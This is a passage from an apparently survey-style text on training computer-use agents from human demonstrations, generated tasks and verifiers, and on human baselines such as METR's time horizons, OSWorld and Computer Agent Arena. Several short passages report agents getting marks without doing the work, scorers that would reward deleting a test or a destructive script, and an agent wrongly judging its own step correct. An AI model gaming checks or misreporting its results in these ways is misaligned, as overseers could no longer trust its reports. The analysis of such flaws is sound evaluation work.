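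Demonstrations solve this by making the right action more likely at every step. If a cloned model continues an attack with a probability of 0.99 at each step, it completes all 60 actions 55% of the time. At 0.9, it succeeds only about once in 550 tries. The cloning therefore has to be good, but even one success in 550 tries is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to improve on.

A designer can also avoid the problem by adding an action for "attack until the block breaks". Earlier Minecraft agents used simplified actions like this, and the best of them found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games. VPT did far better with harder controls, but it also had 70,000 hours of video and much more computing power. Training the cloned model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, and the reinforcement learning then took about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play. The result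 shows that demonstrations can make up for the difficulty of human controls, but not that the controls themselves help an agent play well.

Demonstrations recorded as raw mouse and keyboard input also contain many steps that are of little use for training. Minecraft players do nothing in 35% of frames. Early versions of the cloned model often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, so Baker and colleagues deleted the players' idle frames from the training data. Humphreys and colleagues had already removed most idle steps from their web demonstrations. This makes the agent act more often, but it also removes examples of deliberate waiting, such as when a player stands by a furnace until the iron is ready.

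### Raw inputs in 2025 and 2026

Several developers have since applied VPT's method to ordinary computer programs. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes an inverse dynamics model trained on 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings, which the company used to label videos from a collection of 11 million hours. Such a model needs to look well ahead because pressing the keys for "copy", for example, may change nothing on the screen, and the action becomes clear only when the text is pasted, perhaps minutes later. The inverse dynamics model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) compares only two consecutive screens, which would not be enough to identify a copy that leaves the screen unchanged. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trains its model with the recording tool from OpenCUA, a project that records people at work on ordinary computers.

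Standard Intelligence also compared agents trained on inferred actions with agents trained on the contractors' recordings. Those trained on inferred actions were better at mouse control and at using menus and buttons, but learned typing more slowly. The company attributes the slower typing to errors in the inferred actions. Small errors matter more in typing because one wrong letter spoils a password, while a pointer two pixels off usually still hits the button.

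In games, *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, makes the most explicit argument for raw inputs. An API has to be written for each game, and its commands don't work in other games. Even common GUI-agent actions, such as dragging between two points or pressing a phone's home button, depend on the operating system. Game-TARS uses three lower-level actions: move the mouse by a certain distance, click a mouse button, and press one or more keys. Because all computer games and desktop programs accept these inputs, recordings from all of them can go into the same training set. The team used over 20,000 hours of play from some 500 games, along with recordings of other computer work.

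The results support the argument when the dataset is large but not when it is small. With less than about 10 billion tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes), raw inputs did worse on Minecraft than GUI-style actions. With more Minecraft data, raw inputs nearly matched them. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games then raised the success rate from 42% to 65%, and adding pictures, text and recordings of other agents raised it to 72%. These gains came from the extra data, so they support raw inputs only to the extent that nobody could have translated the same recordings into GUI-style actions. *Game-TARS* argues that such translation takes extensive processing and transfers poorly between games.

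The same input can have different effects in different programs. W moves the player forward in many games but types a letter in a text editor, and the same mouse movement turns the view further in one game than in another. Models trained on many games tend to press the usual key even when the instructions name a different one. To prevent this, the team randomly swapped keys in the recordings and changed the instructions to match, so the model had to read the instructions to learn which key did what. It also rescaled mouse movements at random, so the model had to work out the current sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements.

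Recording raw inputs also requires very accurate timing. The team found that its action log lagged slightly behind the frames. If a frame already shows the pointer's new position when the log records the movement, the model can learn to infer the movement from the frame. In effect, it becomes an inverse dynamics model, which is no use for choosing what to do next. The team corrected the lag by tracking the pointer in each frame and matching its path to the recorded movements.

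The ByteDance team handled repetition differently from OpenAI. In its recordings, more than 90% of actions were the same as the one before, so a model could score well by repeating the previous action. The team kept these steps but gave each repetition half the weight of the one before, so the weights ran $1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{4}$ and so on. Under this rule, the 60 attacks needed for a log count about as much as two separate actions. The model's overall accuracy in predicting actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. It also completed more tasks in the game, with the largest gain in combat.

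Raw inputs make a poor written record for a person checking the agent. A skilled player needs 20 minutes or more, or about 24,000 actions, to get a diamond pickaxe, and a line recording that the mouse moved 120 pixels to the right doesn't show where the pointer ended up. Game-TARS can add reasons to this record because its team had demonstrators think aloud as they played, then trained the model on the edited transcripts. Thinking aloud disrupted the demonstrations, though, because some players stopped playing while they talked. The team therefore used the model to generate new reasons and kept those that led it to the action the person had taken. These reasons help predict the action, but the person may not have had them in mind.

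Other developers have made exploration easier while keeping human controls. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a model to predict how Minecraft's picture changes after each mouse or keyboard input. Their agent, Dreamer 4, practised inside these predictions and learned to find diamonds without playing the real game during training. It used a hundredth of the data behind OpenAI's cloned model. *GTAGym* (2026), a test environment based on a commercial action game, lets an agent specify how long to hold each key. An agent can hold a key for three seconds with a single action, as a person does, instead of deciding 60 times to keep holding it. As with WebGPT's merged scrolling, the agent commits to the whole movement before it receives the pictures a person would see during it.

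Time remains the hardest part of the interface to share. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that keeps up with a running game by predicting six 33-millisecond bursts of input at once. Many larger models are too slow to keep up. GTAGym can pause the game while the model computes its next action, and the ByteDance team paused the browser games in which it compared Game-TARS with people. Game-TARS came close to beginners' scores in most of those games and beat them in two. However, it had as long as it needed for every move, while a person playing a racing game has to decide before the next bend.

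## OpenCUA: recording people at work on ordinary computers

Most office software waits for input, so an agent's speed matters less on an ordinary desktop than in a running game. But a desktop agent has to handle hundreds of different programs, and in early 2025 most public collections of demonstrations covered only phones or websites. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a recording tool for desktop computers, a dataset called AgentNet and a family of agents trained on it. The project came from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, contributed computing power and some of the recordings.

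### Recording a task

The tool runs in the background on a person's own computer. The person starts a recording, does a task with their usual mouse and keyboard, and stops the recording. The tool saves a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard events, and the accessibility tree, which is a text description of the elements on the screen that programs provide for screen readers. The finished agents work from screenshots alone, so unlike CC-Net, they don't rely on a hidden description of the page.

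Wang and colleagues recruited 634 people, including students, staff of annotation companies and workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Recorders chose which tasks to record, using applications and websites from a list of about 200, because people know different professional programs. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps. About 12,000 come from Windows, 5,000 from macOS and 5,000 from Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Recording took six months and cost about $20,000, or roughly 90 cents a task.

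These people used their own computers, but they did the tasks in order to record them. XLANG Lab's *Annotation Pipeline*, the guide for recorders, tells them to avoid irrelevant actions and afterwards to delete every action that someone repeating the task could do without. Followed literally, this rule removes the searching that a learner in an unfamiliar program needs to see. For example, someone who opened two wrong menus before finding the right one would delete both wrong attempts.

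### From events to actions

A typical task produces thousands of raw events, far too many to train on efficiently. A set of fixed rules merges them into actions that an agent can take:

| Recorded events | Action in the training data |
|---|---|
| Pointer moves, button goes down and up | `click` at the final position |
| Button goes down, pointer moves, button goes up | `dragTo` the final position |
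| Many small turns of the wheel in one direction | One `scroll` with the total distance |
| A run of single keystrokes | `write` with the whole text |
| C pressed while Ctrl is down | `hotkey` with both keys |

The full list has about a dozen actions, including `wait` and `terminate`, which ends the task and reports success or failure. Clicks make up around 60% of the data.

Each action also needs a screenshot of what the person saw when choosing it. For each click, Wang and colleagues find when the pointer started moving, then search backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. They don't use the frame at the moment of the click because the pointer is already on the target, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Game-TARS had a similar problem with its lagging log.

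One of the paper's examples shows the result. The task is to open a document called "Destination Columns-A", look up the first word of its second paragraph on Wikipedia, and add the description as a footnote. The recorder has opened the document and selected the word, "Travelers". The raw events for the next three steps might look like this, with invented times:

```
12.40   key down      Ctrl
12.52   key down      C
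12.60   key up        C
12.71   key up        Ctrl
13.90   mouse moves   [60 events, ending on a browser tab]
14.65   button down, then up
16.10   mouse moves   [80 events, ending on the search box]
17.02   button down, then up
```

The rules reduce these events to a `hotkey` and two clicks. For the second click, the frame at 17.02 would show the pointer in the search box, so the search for a screenshot starts at 16.10, when the pointer was still on the tab. The training record for that click then looks roughly like this, with the longer parts summarised in square brackets:

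```
Task:         [look up the word and add a footnote]
Past steps:   [four one-line descriptions, the last two with screenshots]
Screenshot:   [Google results page, with "gpt" in the search box]
Thought:      [the box holds an old search; replace it with "Travelers Wikipedia"]
Action:       [click on the Google search box]
Code:         pyautogui.click(x=0.157, y=0.1229)
```

The coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, so the same record works at any resolution. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, the click lands at about (301, 133).

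The list of past steps makes up for the agent's shorter memory. By default, the agent gets only the three most recent screenshots, so two steps later it no longer has a picture of the document. The person who recorded the task still remembers the word "Travelers", while the agent can read it in the one-line descriptions of steps 2 and 3. WebGPT's list of past actions served the same purpose but contained only the commands, whereas these descriptions also include what the person selected.

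### Reasons written afterwards

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the thought in this record after the recorder had finished, at a cost of about 60 cents a task.

Claude first compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. If not, training skips the step, but the reasoning for later steps can point out the mistake and correct it. Wang and colleagues therefore did not insist on flawless recordings. For a correct step, Claude then writes the reasoning from the task, the history, the screenshots and the recorded action. To help Claude identify the target, the team marks the click in red and adds an enlarged image of that spot.

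An agent trained only on the screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings completed just 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on Ubuntu in which a verifier checks each result. The full recipe reached 18.5% with the same amount of data, but it also changed what history the agent received and what other data went into training. In a narrower test, Wang and colleagues replaced an earlier, shorter style of reasoning that lacked reflection on errors with the new one, and the success rate rose from 11.5% to 15.3%. They suspect that the agent had become better at correcting itself.

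The thoughts are not evidence of what the recorder was thinking. The recorder may have clicked on the search box out of habit, considered going straight to Wikipedia, or followed one of the YouTube tutorials that the team supplied for ideas. Claude would have received the same screenshots and the same click in all three cases, so it would have had no basis for explaining them differently. Its job was to justify a click that had already happened, so its text weighs up both routes and calls the click the most efficient next action.

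The trained agent writes its thought before choosing an action, so its thoughts can affect what it does. When Wang and colleagues had the same agent write only a one-line description before each action, its success rate fell from 18.5% to 16.9%, a small difference on a benchmark where repeated runs often differ by a point or two. The agent learned to explain itself from explanations written to fit a known action, which matters to anyone checking its trace. In the team's study of errors, the agent sometimes inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the step correct.

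### Results, and where scores stand now

On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, OpenCUA-32B completed 34.8% of tasks, compared with 3.9% for the open model it started from. A larger version, released by XLANG Lab in October 2025, reached 45.0%, compared with 5.0% for its starting model. The gains are not due to human demonstrations alone, because both models also trained on general text and images, and the larger one also learned from 8,000 trajectories by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model.

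More recordings helped even when they came from a different operating system than the one the agents were tested on. Increasing the Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 more than doubled the average score on three benchmarks, including OSWorld. The agents evidently learned more than the layout of one system's interface.

Scores have since roughly doubled. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The top system, which can also run code, scores 90.2%. Developers now also test on OSWorld 2.0, whose verifiers check an average of 27 points per task, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6%, counting partly finished work, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% by the same measure, but at only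 41.7% for tasks completed in full, on a version with modified tasks and grading.

These scores don't show how much demonstrations contribute, because the leading companies keep their training data secret. At least one large company still wanted recordings of people in 2026, and its attempt to get them went badly.

### Consent

People who recorded tasks for OpenCUA signed a consent form and decided when to record. They could review the video, actions and accessibility tree before uploading them, and the tool sent nothing to the researchers unless they chose to upload it. A member of the team then checked each task for private information, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated its sensitivity on a four-level scale. The model raised false alarms, such as when a password field appeared on the screen but stayed empty. The team rejected any task that contained private information.

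Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure leaves out of the dataset everyone who understood the risks and declined. It probably also leaves out much ordinary work, since few people would upload a real exchange with a client or a patient. The person recording also can't consent for the other people whose messages appear on the screen.

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks as they worked. Meta argued that agents need real examples of how people use computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Its technology chief told an employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, Meta let staff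 pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Later in June it halted the programme after recorded data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, 2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended in September.

### Using tutorials that people have already published

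Researchers can get demonstrations from online tutorials without recording anyone. *VideoAgentTrek* used an inverse dynamics model, as VPT did, to extract 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos, over three times as many steps as AgentNet contains. Training on these steps raised an agent's score on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%.

An agent can also consult tutorials while it works, without further training. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent search YouTube for each task and discard irrelevant results. A model that reads images then inferred the actions in the remaining videos, cut the videos into short segments and described what each one achieved. Before each action, the agent could pick one segment to follow, or none.

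The agent found usable videos for 211 of the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks it was tested on. On those 211, its success rate rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, or about seven more tasks. Across all 361 tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 43.1%. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, the rate rose from 47.3% to 51.5%, but those videos came from a collection made to teach the skills that WebArena tests.

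Whether a demonstration helped depended on its format. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent a whole video's actions instead of a short segment, it completed 45.8% of the 211 tasks, slightly fewer than with no video. It completed 45.6% when the segments had no screenshots and 44.0% with written tutorials. The gain from short segments with screenshots was small and depended on these choices, so it is not strong evidence for the method.

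### Practising on generated tasks

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only tasks and a way to score the results. Writing verifiers for desktop tasks by hand is slow, so in *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write both the tasks and the verifiers.

One model proposes a task and a program to check whether it has been completed. A second reviews whether the instruction is clear and the program's logic sound. A third tries the task on a live virtual computer to test whether an agent can complete it and whether the program scores the outcome correctly. The models revise the task until it passes or the system discards it.

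In one example, the agent has to apply a style change to all the text in a presentation. The verifier opens the saved file, collects the values of the relevant property from every piece of text into a set, and compares that set with the requested value. If the request is to change the font to Arial, a correct file gives the set {Arial} and scores 1. If one text box is still in Calibri, the set is {Arial, Calibri} and the file scores 0.

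The system produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were suitable for reinforcement learning. An accepted task cost about a dollar, slightly more than an OpenCUA recording if the cost of its written reasoning is excluded. But an agent can attempt a generated task as often as training requires, while a recording contains only one trajectory. These attempts add computing costs. The main experiments used 64 graphics processors and up to 600 virtual computers at once.

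During training, the agent attempts each task eight times. Actions from attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those from attempts below it become less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Lv and colleagues therefore choose tasks according to the agent's recent success rate $p$ on each, with the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

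A task that the agent completes half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it completes 10% or 90% of the time has a weight of 0.28. The system also writes new tasks based on the agent's attempts. It splits tasks the agent fails into easier parts and combines tasks it completes into harder ones.

This training raised the open model Qwen3.5-9B's score on OSWorld from 41.8% to 68.7%, while OpenCUA reached 45.0% with a model eight times as large. The comparison overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because Qwen3.5-9B scored nearly as high as the finished OpenCUA agent before the training began. The practice tasks also covered the same ten application areas as the test, although none copied a test instruction word for word.

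### What demonstrations still contribute

Reinforcement learning has to start from an agent that sometimes succeeds. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that their starting model completed less than about 10% of the time. If an agent succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them. The open models that OpenCUA started from completed around 5% of OSWorld tasks, so they would have succeeded too rarely on most of the benchmark to learn from it this way. Demonstrations can help an agent reach its first successes, as they did for VPT in Minecraft. Splitting hard tasks into easier parts can also help, and may reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needs.

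Demonstrations also show how people do a task, which a check of the final state does not measure. AgentNetBench, a test that Wang and colleagues built from 100 of their recordings, compares each of an agent's actions with several that annotators considered acceptable. It comes closer to measuring whether an agent works as people do, but it also marks down good methods that no annotator thought of. Human methods are not always better, and Wang and colleagues note that the people they recorded may not have known the most effective way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut or a script.

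Automatic rewards can also be wrong about the result. Experts reviewed 160 attempts at the generated tasks and agreed with the verifiers on 82.5%. The verifiers rejected 17 of the 117 attempts that the experts considered successful, and accepted 11 of the 43 that they considered failures. About a quarter of the failed attempts would therefore have earned a reward, and training would have made their actions more likely.

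Lv and colleagues did not measure whether their agent's methods resemble a person's. In one example, the agent downloads a desktop theme through the browser, then unpacks and applies it with terminal commands. Many Linux users would do the same, but the reward does not favour familiar methods. In the presentation task, an agent could change the font through the menus or write a script that rebuilds the file. If the script deleted the speaker notes, the agent would still get full marks from a verifier that checks only the font. If the script failed halfway, a person who took over would have to understand it before finishing the job.

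## Human baselines: putting people in the agent's test environment

An agent's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. OpenCUA's edited recordings of self-chosen tasks can't provide this human baseline. To get one, evaluators have to give people the agent's tasks, preferably in the agent's environment, and record the failures.

### A person in place of the model

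Inspect is open-source software for testing AI models, developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a sandbox to work in, a scorer, and a "solver", which runs the model on the tasks. To test a person, the evaluator replaces the solver with one called `human_cli` and keeps everything else the same.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Human Agent*, the documentation for this feature, uses a hacking exercise as its example. The person has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a Linux machine. Inspect shows them the task description, a way to log in to the machine, and a few commands for managing the attempt. A session might look like this, with an invented flag:

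```
task instructions
task start
[ordinary Linux commands]
task stop
task start
[more Linux commands]
task submit picoCTF{4e1f09b2}
```

The person can use any tool on the machine, connect their own editor to it, and look things up in a browser on their own computer. `task stop` pauses the clock, so the recorded time is accurate only if people use it only when they stop working. The scorer used for the model's answer also marks theirs. Inspect records the terminal session by default, and an evaluator can play it back later, but the recording doesn't include pages the person read in a separate browser.

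Adapting a test for people can reveal that the model was getting extra help. In many existing tests, the solver adds its own instructions to the task, and a person who takes the solver's place doesn't see them. The hacking exercise had this problem, so its developers had to move the full instructions into the task itself.

Cua's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation for a desktop-agent toolkit, describes a more literal way to substitute a person for the model. The evaluator enters `human/human` as the model name, and a human operator answers the requests that would otherwise go to a model.

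### METR's 2,529 hours of attempts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people's times as its unit for measuring AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report over 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, at tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Time people need | Example | What METR asked of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
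| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password | Answer one question |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in a simulation's input files | Reach a target score quickly |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a training script run faster | Score as high as possible in 8 hours |

METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents, using METR's test software, Vivaria. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. It barred AI tools on HCAST but allowed them on RE-Bench, so the RE-Bench scores may be higher than people would have reached without them.

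The same automatic scorers graded people and agents. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks. On the longer tasks, they succeeded 286 times, which is 51% of the 558 attempts the paper reports for HCAST and RE-Bench together, or 62% of the roughly 460 it reports for HCAST alone.

Skilled people failed this often partly because of how METR paid them. A stuck contractor could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. Others lacked the right expertise or stopped for no clear reason. Kwa and colleagues wanted to exclude failures with causes that would not apply to a model, so they dropped all failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the completion times of the successful ones. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

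They then fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent succeeds half the time, and METR calls $h$ the agent's time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, which is how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 worked. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up fewer things and often write the code in one go.

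### What the human times leave out

Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If three more people had given up on the two-hour task after six hours each, it would still count as two hours long. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises this objection and adds that METR mostly cut people off after eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling rate was more robust than any single horizon estimate, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

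Another objection is that METR compares agents with people who always succeed. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, they found a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect data on people's actual success rates is a better standard than a fixed 50%. But the 1.5-hour figure comes from contractors who could earn more by giving up than by persisting, an incentive that doesn't apply to models. Collecting a new baseline that rewards persistence would resolve more than reanalyzing the old one.

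Other errors make tasks look longer. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real issues from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the code's maintainers. On one issue, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81 to produce equally good solutions. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Both groups could read the code, but the maintainers were already familiar with it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

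People also need time to learn the test environment. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Suppose this takes five minutes on every task. A fix that needs one minute of work is then recorded as six minutes and one that needs five is recorded as ten, so five times as much work appears to take less than twice as long.

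This may help explain a result in Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took people two minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR had staff do the shortest tasks in a separate web app instead of its usual shared environment. The shared environment adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would badly distort the timing of a question that takes two seconds to answer. In the web app, the clock started after staff had read the general instructions.

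Very long tasks have the opposite problem, because few people have attempted them under test conditions. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people an estimated eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR has since warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds tasks estimated to take people far longer still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

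### Finding broken tasks

If every agent fails a task, the task may be hard or impossible. A person completing it in the same environment shows that it is possible. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each task at least once, often a staff member whose time did not count towards the baseline. They also dropped five of the original 71 SWAA tasks because more than one person had failed them.

A successful attempt does not show that the scorer works. Someone who fixes a bug will get full marks even if the scorer would also give full marks for deleting the test. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks and redefined 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scorer made errors, or an agent could easily get the marks without doing the work. Evaluators therefore need to read agents' successful attempts as well as people's.

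### OSWorld: people and agents at the same desktop

People completed 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld when the benchmark's developers tested them in 2024. OpenCUA scored 45% on the same benchmark, and *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent models with reported scores between 78.7% and 86.1%.

The human and agent scores are less directly comparable than they appear, because the agents were tested on OSWorld-Verified and the human score predates its corrections. Some of the tasks that people failed in 2024 may have been broken, in which case people would also do better on the corrected version.

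OSWorld 2.0 replaced the original's short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. Information can arrive while the agent is working, or the agent may have to piece it together from several files. When the benchmark came out, the best agent finished 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with credit for partly finished work. Agents that had overtaken people on the short tasks lost track of requirements and skipped the final check.

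Speed has changed as much as accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study, OSWorld-Human, which found that agents took longer than people on the original tasks. In their own tests, they timed each task from when the agent received the instruction until it finished or reached its limit. On 50 representative OSWorld tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the same model, set to reason more, took about 15 minutes per task and scored 75.0%, with credit for partly finished work. People needed 1.6 hours, roughly six times as long, but the agent left part of the work undone and the two figures cover different selections of tasks.

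Step counts are harder to compare than times. GPT-6 Astra often sends several actions in one response. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. The number of responses can therefore change a lot even when the agent does much the same work on the screen.

A high step count can also mean that an agent is having difficulty with the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 56 steps per task on a low reasoning setting and 32.5 on a higher one. On the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. More reasoning cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds and raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6%.

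### Computer Agent Arena: people as judges

OSWorld can only include tasks whose results a program can check. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the lab behind OpenCUA, lets people set their own tasks and judge the results.

A user opens a Windows or Ubuntu desktop in a web browser, prepares it by uploading files or opening programs, and writes an instruction. Two unnamed agents then attempt it on identical copies of that desktop. The user watches the two screen recordings side by side, marks whether each agent succeeded, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals which agents they were only after the user has made these judgments.

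After removing unsuitable submissions, the team had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users, most of them paid workers. When three people judged the same attempts independently, they agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The team ranked 12 agents from users' votes, using the same type of formula as WebGPT's reward model. Claude Sonnet 4 led with 1,167 points, while CoAct-1, an agent that can also write code and call tools, had 1,043. The 124-point gap means that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to CoAct-1 about 67% of the time.

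Correctness had the strongest link with users' votes. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the one that was faster or took fewer steps. In 100 cases examined more closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to correct its mistakes.

Agents could also stop to ask the user a question. Those that asked once or twice won more often than those that never asked or asked more than twice. This does not prove that asking helps, because stronger agents such as Claude Sonnet 4 were also better at judging when to ask.

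CoAct-1's results show how much users depended on the screen recording when judging agents. CoAct-1 completed 60.1% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, but users marked only 41.8% of its attempts as correct. They ranked it just below OpenAI's Operator, even though they marked only 37.4% of Operator's attempts as correct. The gap in rank is small and CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, but Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for users' distrust. CoAct-1 often chose the wrong tool, and the resulting errors did not appear in the recording. Users could see Operator misclick, but when CoAct-1's code failed, they saw only that the work hadn't been done.

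### Equal access under unequal conditions

A person using a desktop sees the screen continuously, while an agent gets separate screenshots. Most test set-ups take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to at most 28 milliseconds and expected GPT-6 Astra to finish sooner. Time spent waiting for the computer fell from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the average time to complete a task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

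Screenshots were now arriving before the programs had reacted. In one case, the agent opened the "Save As" window and received a screenshot without it. It asked for another, which came 5.8 seconds later and showed the window open. A person would have seen the window appear and carried on. Aggarwal and colleagues kept the usual delay for their main tests, since it gives programs time to respond. They also checked whether each click and keystroke arrived as intended, and found several errors in widely used tools for desktop agents. These errors may have caused some of the agents' failures in tests run with those tools.

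The test environment can handicap people. DeepMind's crowdworkers faced a network delay, and a programmer without their usual editor may be slower for reasons unrelated to the task. Inspect solves the editor problem by letting people connect their own, but this gives them a tool the model doesn't have. If people had to use exactly the same interface as the model, their results would reflect their unfamiliarity with it as well as their skill.

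The choice of tasks can favour people or agents even when both use the same interface. Most HCAST tasks need no vision, and an agent can solve all of them by editing text and typing commands. Kwa and colleagues say they focused on text because current models are better at it. In reply to questions about fairness, METR says its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so neither side needs background knowledge. This design addresses the complaint about missing context, but it also excludes the work in which experienced employees have the greatest advantage.

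METR's contractors worked in Vivaria, but in January 2026 METR moved its tests of models to Inspect, so people and models no longer shared an environment. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. On the enlarged set of tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizons in both programs, so the move probably did little harm to the comparison with people.

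AI assistance is the hardest tool to make a rule about. Many programmers now use it every day, so banning it takes away one of their normal tools, but allowing it means measuring a person and a model together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial that allowed it. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The trial measures how much more the newer model helped, but it had no group working unaided, so it can't show how much of either result came from the people.

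## Watching a computer-use agent and taking over: what user studies found

The people in those baseline tests did the tasks themselves, whereas people who use a desktop or web agent have to tell whether the agent is doing the task properly and step in when it isn't. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that Microsoft Research built to study this kind of oversight.

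### Steering an agent in a shared browser

Suppose someone asks Magentic-UI to put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart on a restaurant's website. The agent first writes a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary English. The person can edit the list and has to accept it before the agent starts. A plan written as a small program would allow more complicated instructions, but most people would find it harder to read.

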